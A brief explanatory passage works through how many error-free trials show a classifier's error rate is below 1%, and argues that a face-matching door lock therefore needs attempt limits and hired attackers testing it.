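A classifier with a 1% error rate has a 95% chance of making at least one error in 299 independent tries. The same calculation is why testing for an error rate below 1% takes 299 error-free images, so a classifier that only just meets that limit would probably fail against an attacker who gets as many tries as the tester had. A face-matching door lock should therefore limit the number of attempts, and its maker should hire people to attack it before relying on the map.
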